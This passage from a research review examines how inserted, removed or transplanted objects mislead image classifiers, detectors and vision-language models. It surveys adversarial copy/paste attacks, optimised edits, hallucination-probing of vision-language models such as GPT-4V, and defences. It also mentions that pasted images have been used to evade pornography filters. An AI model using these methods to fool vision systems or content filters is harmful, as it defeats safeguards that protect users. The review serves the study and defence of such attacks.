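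Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the closest classes to the most distant, depending on the model. Even CLIP, which was trained with captions, followed this pattern. On some backgrounds, though, accuracy rose with distance, and these were more often human-made settings than natural ones. The curves also had a different shape when distance was based on a dictionary of word meanings or on how CLIP represents the class names. So the fall follows the visual similarities that classifiers learn, and a tester who chose "unrelated" objects by their names might not find it.

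### Where the evidence for the object is lost

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside ViT-B/16, a vision transformer in which an extra token collects information from the picture's squares for the final answer. They worked out which class each square indicated at each stage of processing.

In some of the wrong answers, many squares still pointed to the right object. The right class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases, usually in second place. The researchers wrote a rule that switches to the second-placed class if the top two scores are close, the squares supporting the second class form a compact cluster, and the two classes aren't near neighbours. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Including its effect on other errors, it raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The researchers chose the rule's settings using the same 75,000 pictures,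 so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

Most of the decline with distance had another cause. As the object and background became less similar, the main increase was in pictures where few squares pointed to the object. This fits feature interference, because the surroundings seem to change the local evidence before the network combines it. The result supports the 2018 explanation only indirectly, because ViT-B/16 is a different kind of network and names only one object.

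### Replacing objects by inpainting

In most of these studies, the edges of the pasted object may have caused the effect. COinCO, Yang and colleagues' dataset of 97,722 edited COCO photographs, avoids pasted edges because Stable Diffusion generated the replacement objects.

The three vision-language models judged whether a new object fitted the picture by its location, its size and the other objects present. Failing any one of these criteria was enough for the object to count as out of context. For the last criterion, the models were instructed to fail an object only if it could never appear together with another object in the picture.

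Detectors often missed the generated objects. YOLOv8x, the detector used to screen the dataset, missed about a third of those that people had confirmed, and the newer YOLOv11x missed 49%. The odd settings didn't necessarily cause these misses, because some objects were badly drawn. The full dataset can't show whether the settings were the cause, because YOLOv8x had already screened it.

Yang and colleagues also trained small vision-language models to judge context. On a test set with equal numbers of fitting and unfitting objects, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 65.9% for size, from 67.6% to 75.4% for location and from 75.5% to 79.9% for objects appearing together. They took the larger gains in size and location on unedited photographs as a sign that the models had learned about context rather than traces of inpainting. That argument is weaker than it looks because every object in an unedited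 photograph counts as fitting, so a model that judged an object to fit whenever it found no traces of inpainting would also do well.

Another experiment measured how much the surroundings reveal about an object. A network received edited pictures with the replaced region marked and had to name the kind of object originally there. It was right 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.25% for random guessing among the 80 categories. It chose the right broad group, such as animals or vehicles, 35.1% of the time. The size and shape of the marked region may have helped, so the scene may not account for all of this accuracy.

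### Objects that mislead vision-language models

A vision-language model can also fail by reporting an absent object that it associates with the inserted one. In *AutoHallusion*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024) built a program that looks for such errors. It queries the model to find which objects the model does and doesn't associate with a scene. It may then paste a cooking pot into an office and check whether the model reports the pot. Or it may insert one of two associated objects, such as a coffee maker, and check whether the model reports the other, such as coffee beans. A third strategy is to remove an object that is strongly associated with the scene.

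Inserting an unsuitable object reportedly worked in 96% to 98% of generated scenes and in all of the COCO scenes, for five models that included GPT-4V-Turbo and Claude 3. But the program asks several questions about each picture and counts a success if the model gives one wrong answer or two answers that contradict each other, so these rates can't serve as error rates for single questions.

Comparing different inserted objects is more informative. Wu and colleagues used the same method to paste unsuitable, random and suitable objects into generated scenes, and questioned GPT-4V-Turbo. The table gives the percentage of cases with each kind of error.

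| Inserted object | Wrong about its presence | Wrong about its position | Contradictory about its presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 62.0 | 71.2 | 88.5 |
| Random | 50.5 | 74.9 | 89.0 |
| Suitable | 27.5 | 70.9 | 85.5 |

All three groups had the same kind of pasted edges, which the researchers admit are easy to see, so the edges can't explain the gap between 62.0% and 27.5%. The scene seems to affect whether the model reports the object, although some objects may also have been easier to recognise than others. Position errors and contradictions hardly depended on how well the object fit the scene.

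An object's size mattered about as much as its context. When the researchers enlarged unsuitable objects from 100 to 400 pixels, in pictures 1,024 pixels wide, errors about whether they were present fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. A tester who compares suitable and unsuitable objects therefore has to keep their sizes equal.

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) separates the effects of the object and its surroundings more directly. It replaces objects in COCO photographs with others that fit the scene to varying degrees, then adds noise to either the object or the context. The surroundings helped vision-language models identify an object that fitted the scene, even when noise obscured it, but distracted the models when the object didn't fit.

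A test on unedited photographs, where editing artefacts can't be the cause, points the same way. *ORIC* (2025) keeps the photograph and changes the question. For a rural scene whose only animal is a cow, it replaces "Is there a truck?" with "Is there a sheep?", which names something absent but expected. In a small sample, CLIP gave such objects a higher matching score than the objects in the original questions (22.87 against 20.18). *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which vision-language models recognised objects less well in unexpected scenes and also reported expected objects that weren't there.

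Recent classifiers and vision-language models thus still have trouble with objects in unsuitable scenes. None of these newer studies repeats the 2018 test, in which the tester slides an object across a photograph and counts changes in the other detections. The evidence that an inserted object can disrupt other detections comes from detectors of 2018 and 2019, and it's uncertain how often an insertion makes current detectors miss a distant object such as a cup. COinCO would be a convenient starting point for testing this, because COCO already provides the labels and outlines of the objects that weren't replaced.

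## Edits made to fool a classifier

Researchers who study attacks automate the search for an edit that fools the classifier. A program chooses the object to insert, its position or its appearance, and uses the classifier's output to decide which choices to keep. Success rates are therefore often high, but they depend heavily on how the researchers define success.

### What the attacker knows and may change

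An attacker with white-box access can calculate how each small change to a picture would alter the classifier's output, and adjust the picture step by step until the answer is wrong. An attacker with only black-box access can't calculate this, but can run the search on a different model and hope that the result also fools the target. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this with edited portraits in *SemanticAdv*. Portraits they had optimised against their own face-recognition network also passed as the wrong person on the commercial service Face++ in 67.7% of cases, and on AliYun in 36.5%. When the services required a closer match, the rates fell to 48.2% and 19.5%.

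Attacks also differ in what the attacker may edit. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* limits its square patches to one-sixteenth of the picture, or 56 × 56 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture. Its attacker can't choose the photograph or the position, so a patch meant for pictures of bees has to work in any of them, at any position. Tian and colleagues let their attacker choose both the object and the photograph to insert it into.

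Pixel perturbations usually have to stay below a size limit, such as a change of at most 8 to each brightness value on the scale from 0 to 255. A person would probably still give a picture changed this little its original label. An object-level edit can't stay within the limit, since replacing a dark mouse (brightness 25) with pale desk (180) changes a pixel by 155.

Without the limit, researchers need another way to establish that the classifier is wrong. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* counts an attack as successful if the classifier disagrees with an oracle, such as a person:

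f(x′) ≠ h(x′)

Here x′ is the edited picture, f(x′) is the classifier's answer and h(x′) is the person's answer. An edit succeeds only if the classifier's answer differs from the right answer for the edited picture, so a correct switch from "mouse" to "keyboard" doesn't count.

Pictures of this kind are called unrestricted adversarial examples. Qiu and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper with that title, add that such a picture should still look realistic. A photograph with a hard-edged square pasted into it can meet the first condition without looking realistic. Checking either condition properly requires human judges, so many studies use the dataset's label for the inserted object instead.

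### Choosing the photographs for a transplant

Tian and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifier ResNet-152 by transplanting objects between photographs. In their example, they cut the eggnog out of one photograph, resized it, and put it in place of the cup in another. The classifier labelled the result "can opener" with a probability of 0.9987.

They tested the two attacks separately: making the classifier miss the transplanted object, and making it falsely detect the object that the transplant replaced.

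The program uses the object-relevancy score to choose photographs. It takes the object from a photograph with a low preservation score, because the classifier tended to stop recognising that object when its background changed. It takes the background from a photograph with a low removal score, because the classifier tended to give the same answer after the original object was removed.

For each experiment, the researchers drew 50 random pairs of labels and made 100 composites per pair with each way of choosing.

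| Attack | What counts as success | Random choice | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Any top label except the inserted object's | 1,800 (36.0%) | 3,310 (66.2%) |
| False report | The replaced object's label | 629 (12.6%) | 1,288 (25.8%) |

Guided choice did better than random choice for 45 of the 50 pairs in the missed-object attack, by factors from 1.02 to 16.17. In the false-report attack it did better for 33 pairs, equally well for three and worse for 14. Those 14 pairs were hard for both methods. Random choice succeeded 113 times on them and guided choice 40 times.

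Guided choice requires extra runs of the classifier. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so scoring one class with the 25 preserving edits and another with the 13 removing edits takes up to 1,900 runs. An attacker could instead use those runs to test random composites, about a third of which would succeed in the missed-object attack. Guided choice makes more sense for someone who can reuse the scores, which is possible because each score belongs to a single photograph rather than a pair.

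### Failures that poor compositing may have caused

The missed-object attack succeeds if the classifier gives any of the 999 ImageNet labels other than the object's own. The classifier may do so because the object became too small, the cut-out is missing part of it, or the pasted border looks like something else. It may also name another object that is in the picture.

The gap between 36.0% and 66.2% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both groups went through the same compositing. But two-thirds of the preservation score comes from edits that also paste or blend the object into new backgrounds. An object that is tiny, half hidden or badly cut out will score poorly on those edits, so the program will select it for the attack. Part of the gap may therefore reflect bad cut-outs rather than the classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

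Random damage is much less likely to produce a false report here, because the classifier would have to give one particular label out of 1,000. A different weakness of this attack is that guided choice favours photographs that kept their label after the object was removed. A photograph can keep its label because the label is still correct, as in most false alarms of the later removal test. If one of two cups in a photograph were replaced and the classifier answered "cup", the attack would count as successful. In the eggnog example, "cup" might be a fair answer anyway.

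Tian and colleagues don't report showing the composites to people. The five students in their study judged explanations of the classifier's answers on ordinary photographs. So neither success rate gives the share of composites that a person would label correctly but the classifier wouldn't.

The missed-object figures would be easier to interpret with a control in which the attacker's program transplants each object into another photograph of its own class. If, hypothetically, the classifier missed 20% of those objects, compositing alone could explain 20 of the 36 percentage points for random choice.

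### From generated patterns to ordinary objects

For a copy/paste attack, someone has to guess which ordinary object will mislead the classifier. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* gets its guesses from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. A program adjusts BigGAN's internal values to produce a patch that minimises

average of loss(f(picture with patch), target label) + roughness penalty

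The loss is small when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. The program averages the loss over many pictures, positions and distortions, so the patch can't depend on one photograph. The penalty discourages fine speckle. The program changes the generator's internal values rather than individual pixels, so the patches tend to contain shapes that people can describe.

Patches that changed a classifier's label from "bee" to "fly" contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that the classifier would label a bee plus colourful balls as a fly, and tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The label changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

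The test with a real object matters because a generated patch might fool the classifier through fine detail that nobody notices. No program had tuned the photograph of the traffic light, so its success suggests that the coloured circles themselves were responsible.

The published examples are favourable. For most attacks, the researchers tried ten natural patches, and they show the six source pictures out of 50 in which the target label gained most. They also tried the reverse, pasting bees into pictures of traffic lights to get "fly", but don't claim that those answers are necessarily mistakes. A bee looks enough like a fly that adding one may have given the classifier good evidence for an insect.

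The paper cites cases outside research in which people used a cruder version of the method, inserting smaller pictures into pornographic images to get past automatic filters.

### An automated search for objects to paste

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the human guess with a search program called SNAFUE. To make envelopes look like cartons to a classifier, for example, it works as follows:

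1. It generates ten patches that turn "envelope" into "carton".
2. It runs these patches and a large collection of natural pictures through the classifier, and records the values in the layer just before the final answer.
3. It finds the 300 natural pictures whose values are most similar to those of any generated patch, measured by the cosine between the two lists of numbers. It skips pictures for which "carton" is among the classifier's top ten labels, since otherwise it would mostly find cartons.
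4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of envelopes and keeps the ten that raise the probability of "carton" most.

The paper gives the size of the collection as 265,457 pictures, but its counts for the separate sources add up to 245,457. The classifier needs to process the collection only once, because every attack uses the same recorded values.

Casper and colleagues define a patch's success rate as the share of pictures that get the target label after patching minus the share that got it before patching. If the classifier labeled 2% of envelope pictures "carton" before patching and 60% with a cat pasted in, the success rate would be 58%.

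The program found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks the researchers knew from earlier papers. They then attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes five times, targeting each of the five labels the classifier most often confused with that class. The table shows how many patches reached a success rate of at least 50%.

| Patches tested | Reached 50% |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 natural patches, similar classes | 6.9% |
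| Control: crops from pictures of the target class | 10.4% |
| Only the best natural patch for each of the 5,000 pairs | 19.3% |
| 1,000 natural patches, unrelated classes | 0.1% |

The control patches were cropped from the middle of pictures of the target class and screened just as strictly. A piece of a real carton may make "carton" a reasonable answer, so the control is a baseline rather than an attack. Even so, only about one crop in ten changed the classifier's answer to the target class. Pictures that the classifier didn't strongly associate with the target were about two-thirds as effective.

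Some of the combinations probably reflect what the training photographs contain. Adding cats made the classifier label envelopes as cartons, and adding young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. Other combinations are harder to explain this way. Red and orange cars had a similar effect to fiddler crabs, and parallel lines had a similar effect to spatulas, apparently because the network represents each pair similarly.

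For 4,999 of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. Each pair had 500 chances, with ten patches tried on each of 50 photographs, so this shows only that some failure nearly always exists. The researchers also seem to have measured success on the same validation photographs they used to pick the ten patches, so the rates on new photographs would probably be lower.

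The search did much worse between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic object, such as a trolleybus or a street sign, with the risk of self-driving cars missing pedestrians in mind. Most generated patches fooled the classifier on more than half of the pictures, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. About 54% of the natural patches fooled it on at least one picture.

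An experiment in the earlier paper also suggests that pasting an ordinary photograph of an object into an unrelated scene rarely makes the classifier label the scene as that object. When researchers pasted small photographs of the target class into random pictures, the classifier gave the target label an average probability of only 0.0024.

### What pasted squares show about realistic edits

These attacks paste a square photograph of a cat, with its own background and a hard edge, at a random place on a photograph of an envelope. The result does not look very realistic. Nothing supports the cat, and its size isn't matched to the envelope's. The attack therefore shows that the classifier associates cats and envelopes with cartons, but not that it would misclassify an ordinary photograph of a cat on an envelope.

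A properly made transplant could have a weaker effect, because cutting out the cat would remove the square frame and background that came with it. But the new picture would also look more like the training photographs of cats in boxes, which might strengthen the effect by making "carton" more likely.

The square also hides part of the original object, which matters most when the two classes are similar. SNAFUE found that pasted cats make the classifier mistake photocopiers for printers, but a photocopier with its control panel covered may look like a printer to people too. Subtracting the success rate on unpatched pictures doesn't correct for this, but subtracting the rate with plain grey squares pasted at the same positions would. Covering a sleeve is unlikely to make a garment look like a trolleybus, so the weak results between unrelated classes may be closer to the effect of the pasted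 content alone.

Photographing a real arrangement of objects would remove doubts about the pasting. For *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, researchers printed the best ten of 100 generated patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a backpack and a banana. The target label's probability averaged 0.31 but varied widely between photographs. Researchers could photograph a real cat with a real envelope in the same way, without printing anything.

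### Changing an object's appearance

An attacker can also leave the object where it is and change how it looks. In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele attacked the object detector YOLOv3 this way. For example, their program removes a cow by inpainting, redraws it in the same pose with different colours and textures, and pastes it back.

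If the program could choose any appearance, it would drift towards unrealistic pictures that fool the detector for uninteresting reasons. The researchers therefore limit it to mixtures of real cows. The network that redraws the cow describes the appearance of each part, such as the head, by a list of numbers V. For part k,

V(k) = α₁ × V₁(k) + α₂ × V₂(k) + …

where V₁, V₂ and so on come from photographs of other cows, and the weights α are never negative and add up to 1. If one value is 0.2 for one cow and 0.8 for another, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.65, and no choice of weights can give a value outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Each part has its own weights, so the head can resemble one cow and the legs another. The program adjusts the weights in ten steps to increase the detector's error.

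The table gives the detector's score, from 0 to 100, on about 37,000 photographs, and the share of objects for which its confidence fell.

| What the program optimised | Detector's score | Confidence fell, edited objects | Confidence fell, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2 | – | – |
| Appearance of one object | 62.4 | 75% | 59% |
| Appearance and position of one object | 59.5 | 78% | 59% |
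| Appearance and position of two objects | 46.5 | 77% | 62% |

The fall from 81.2 exaggerates the effect, because the detector had been trained on these COCO photographs. On unedited COCO photographs it hadn't seen, it scored only 46.1. Redrawing an object may lower the score partly by replacing something the detector had memorised. The comparison doesn't include objects redrawn without optimisation, which would show how much of the fall this explains.

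The confidence figures include any fall, however small. If the edits had no systematic effect on confidence in the other objects, it would still fall slightly for about half of them by chance, so 59% is weak evidence that an edit affects confidence in objects elsewhere in the photograph. Some of the other objects were also partly covered when the program moved the edited one.

To check the labels, Shetty and colleagues showed each of 250 real and 250 edited objects to three human judges, with a box around the object and a proposed label. The majority accepted the label for 99% of the real objects and 93% of the edited ones. The judges had an easier task than the detector, because they only had to confirm a label for a marked object.

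The judges also rated how typical each object looked, from 1 to 5. Most real objects scored 4 or 5, and edited ones tended to score between 2 and 3. For real objects, the detector's accuracy was above 70% for those rated 5 but between 35% and 40% for those rated 1 to 3. The edits seem to expose a weakness that also affects unedited photographs, even if they exaggerate its size.

Among other failures, the detector labelled a recoloured cow as a horse and a white dog among sheep as a sheep. It also failed on a stop sign that blended into its background, which is the least surprising of the three because camouflage also fools people.

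### Visible edits that carry a computed pattern

An edit can be visible and still owe its effect to a pattern that people don't notice. For street scenes, Qiu and colleagues use a network that draws a picture from a map of labels such as "road" and "pedestrian". They add a car to the map beside a pedestrian, turn the old and new versions into grids of internal values, and mix the two:

mixed value = β × original value + (1 − β) × edited value

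The network then turns the mixed grid back into a picture. A program searches for weights β that push a semantic segmentation model towards the attacker's chosen output, and it penalizes weights that change abruptly from one position to the next. The grid has 16 × 16 positions with 1,024 values at each, so there can be up to 262,144 weights.

The edits caused the segmentation model to miss a pedestrian in one example and to label a cyclist as a pedestrian in another. Qiu and colleagues report a success rate of 83.8%, give or take 11.2 points. This is the share of pixels that received the label the attacker wanted, not the share of pictures in which the attack worked. If the count includes the whole picture and the pedestrian covers 3% of it, a model unaffected by the attack could still match the target on up to 97% of the pixels.

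The car alone may have had little effect. In the experiments with faces, plain edits such as a new hair colour fooled the recognition network in at most 0.31% of cases. After optimisation, at least one of 17 edits fooled it for every face. The street scenes have no similar comparison, so they don't show that an ordinary parked car would make the model miss a pedestrian.

The human check also covered only faces. Seventy-seven people saw an original and an attacked portrait for two seconds and chose the one that looked more reasonable. They chose the attacked portrait in 39.1% of 2,620 trials, where 50% would mean the two looked equally reasonable. For a pixel attack strong enough to be visible, the figure was 30.3%.

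Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Attack*, apply a similar idea to typed instructions, which GPT-4 can write. A diffusion model edits the picture according to the instruction, using a formula like the one that controls how closely a generated object follows its reference:

prediction = P₀ + s₁ × α × (P₁ − P₀) + s₂ × β × (P₂ − P₁)

P₀ is the model's prediction without guidance, P₁ is its prediction given the original picture, and P₂ is its prediction given both the picture and the instruction. The fixed numbers s₁ and s₂ set how strongly the picture and the instruction influence the result. In an ordinary edit, α and β are 1 everywhere. The attack lets α and β vary between 0 and 1 at each position and searches for values that fool the classifier, while another condition keeps the result similar to the original.

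Liu and colleagues tested a classifier that led a public ranking for resistance to pixel attacks. Its accuracy under attack fell from 59.56% to 4.98%. The instructions changed shapes, colours, weather, backgrounds, lighting and artistic style, so many of the edits affected the whole picture. The result shows that resistance to faint noise doesn't protect against visible changes, but it isn't a success rate for inserting or removing objects. Changing an object's shape can also change its correct label, so the figure is valid only if people still recognise the object.

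### Visible objects and pixel noise in vision-language models

An attacker who targets a vision-language model can choose the question as well as the edit. The 2024 program by Wu and colleagues attacked models this way by pasting cooking pots into images of offices, and it needed no hidden pattern. An attacker could also use removals like those in *MissingBench-Verified*, which still misled such models in 2026.

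Pixel noise can change a model's answer in a similar way without a visible edit. An attacker with white-box access can search for faint noise that makes a model report a cat in an empty room. The picture still shows an empty room, so the attack tests the model's resistance to noise, not its understanding of cats or rooms. Its success rate shouldn't be added to those for real insertions.

A visible edit that a program has optimised against the model falls between the two. A tester can separate the effect of the optimisation from that of the edit itself by making the same edit without optimisation, as in the experiments with faces.

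### Defending by covering parts of the picture

Some defences assume that the attacker controls only a small area of the picture. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) covers one part of the picture after another and compares the classifier's predictions. The paper tests this method on small pictures of digits, clothes and common objects.

The digit pictures in the tests measure 28 × 28 pixels. To defend against a patch of at most 5 × 5, the program covers part of the picture with a 7 × 7 grey square, which fits in 22 × 22 = 484 positions. The classifier, which was trained on partly covered pictures, runs once for each position. In nine neighbouring positions, the square hides the patch completely, so the attacker can't influence those nine labels. The simplest version of the defence looks for blocks of nine neighbouring positions that all give the same label, and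 reports an attack if it finds blocks for two different labels.

If the patch produces a block of wrong answers, the block of right answers beside it reveals the attack. Otherwise, the program returns the right label. For many pictures, McCoyd and colleagues can prove that no patch up to the assumed size would succeed, whatever its appearance or position.

The proof requires knowing the patch's shape and maximum size in advance. An inserted object can have any outline and may fill a fifth of the photograph, and a square large enough to hide it could also hide the real subject. The method also becomes slow. Against a patch of 56 × 56 pixels in a picture of 224 × 224, a square two pixels wider than the patch has 167 × 167 = 27,889 positions. Moving the square in larger steps would save time but would require a larger square.

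The program could also mistake an ordinary photograph for an attack, because photographs often contain several objects. Covering the mouse on a desk, for example, may correctly change the answer from "mouse" to "keyboard". Covering also doesn't help against removal, since hiding the filled area doesn't bring the object back.

### Training on edited pictures

Training a detector on attacked photographs modestly improves its performance on ordinary ones. Shetty and colleagues trained their detector further on a mix of original and attacked photographs, attacked the improved detector, and repeated this for a total of four rounds. They compared it with a detector given extra training on originals only. The score rose from 46.2 to 47.1 on COCO, from 66.9 to 67.7 on another collection of everyday photographs, and from 38.8 to 40.8 on UnRel, where objects appear in unusual situations.

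This worked only when the edits stayed realistic. When the researchers let the program choose appearances outside the range of real objects, the scores were 45.8, 65.3 and 37.9, all lower than the scores without any attacked pictures.

These scores, like the gains from the earlier training with removed objects, measure accuracy on unedited photographs. They don't measure how well the new detector would resist an attacker who runs the search again.

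Training against one kind of attack may also give little protection against another. Qiu and colleagues trained a face classifier to resist pixel noise. It classified 46.7% of pictures correctly under a pixel attack, but only 10% under their own attack, which changes visible features. The experiment used only ten people's faces, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction agrees with the result from *Instruct2Attack*. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* reports that training on its own generated patches did help against them.

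### Looking for traces of the edit

A defender can also try to detect the edit and reject the picture before using the classifier's answer. The forensic programs and realism networks described earlier help detect plain pasting, but an attacker who knows the detector can include it in the search and keep only the edits it misses.

Detectors built for other attacks may fail completely. Qiu and colleagues tested one that checks whether a face-recognition network's output depends on recognisable features of the face. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary portraits, it flagged 8% of the attacked ones, which is no better than flagging at random.

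False alarms are a problem even for a good detector, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 pictures are attacks, and that a detector flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the other pictures. It would flag 90 attacks and 4,995 harmless pictures, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Many harmless photographs also contain edits, such as a stranger removed from a holiday picture, and a forensic program can't identify the purpose of an edit.

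An attacker who can reach the scene doesn't need to edit the photograph. If a real object placed beside a bee or envelope misleads the classifier, the camera records both under the same light and with the same noise, so the photograph contains no trace of editing.
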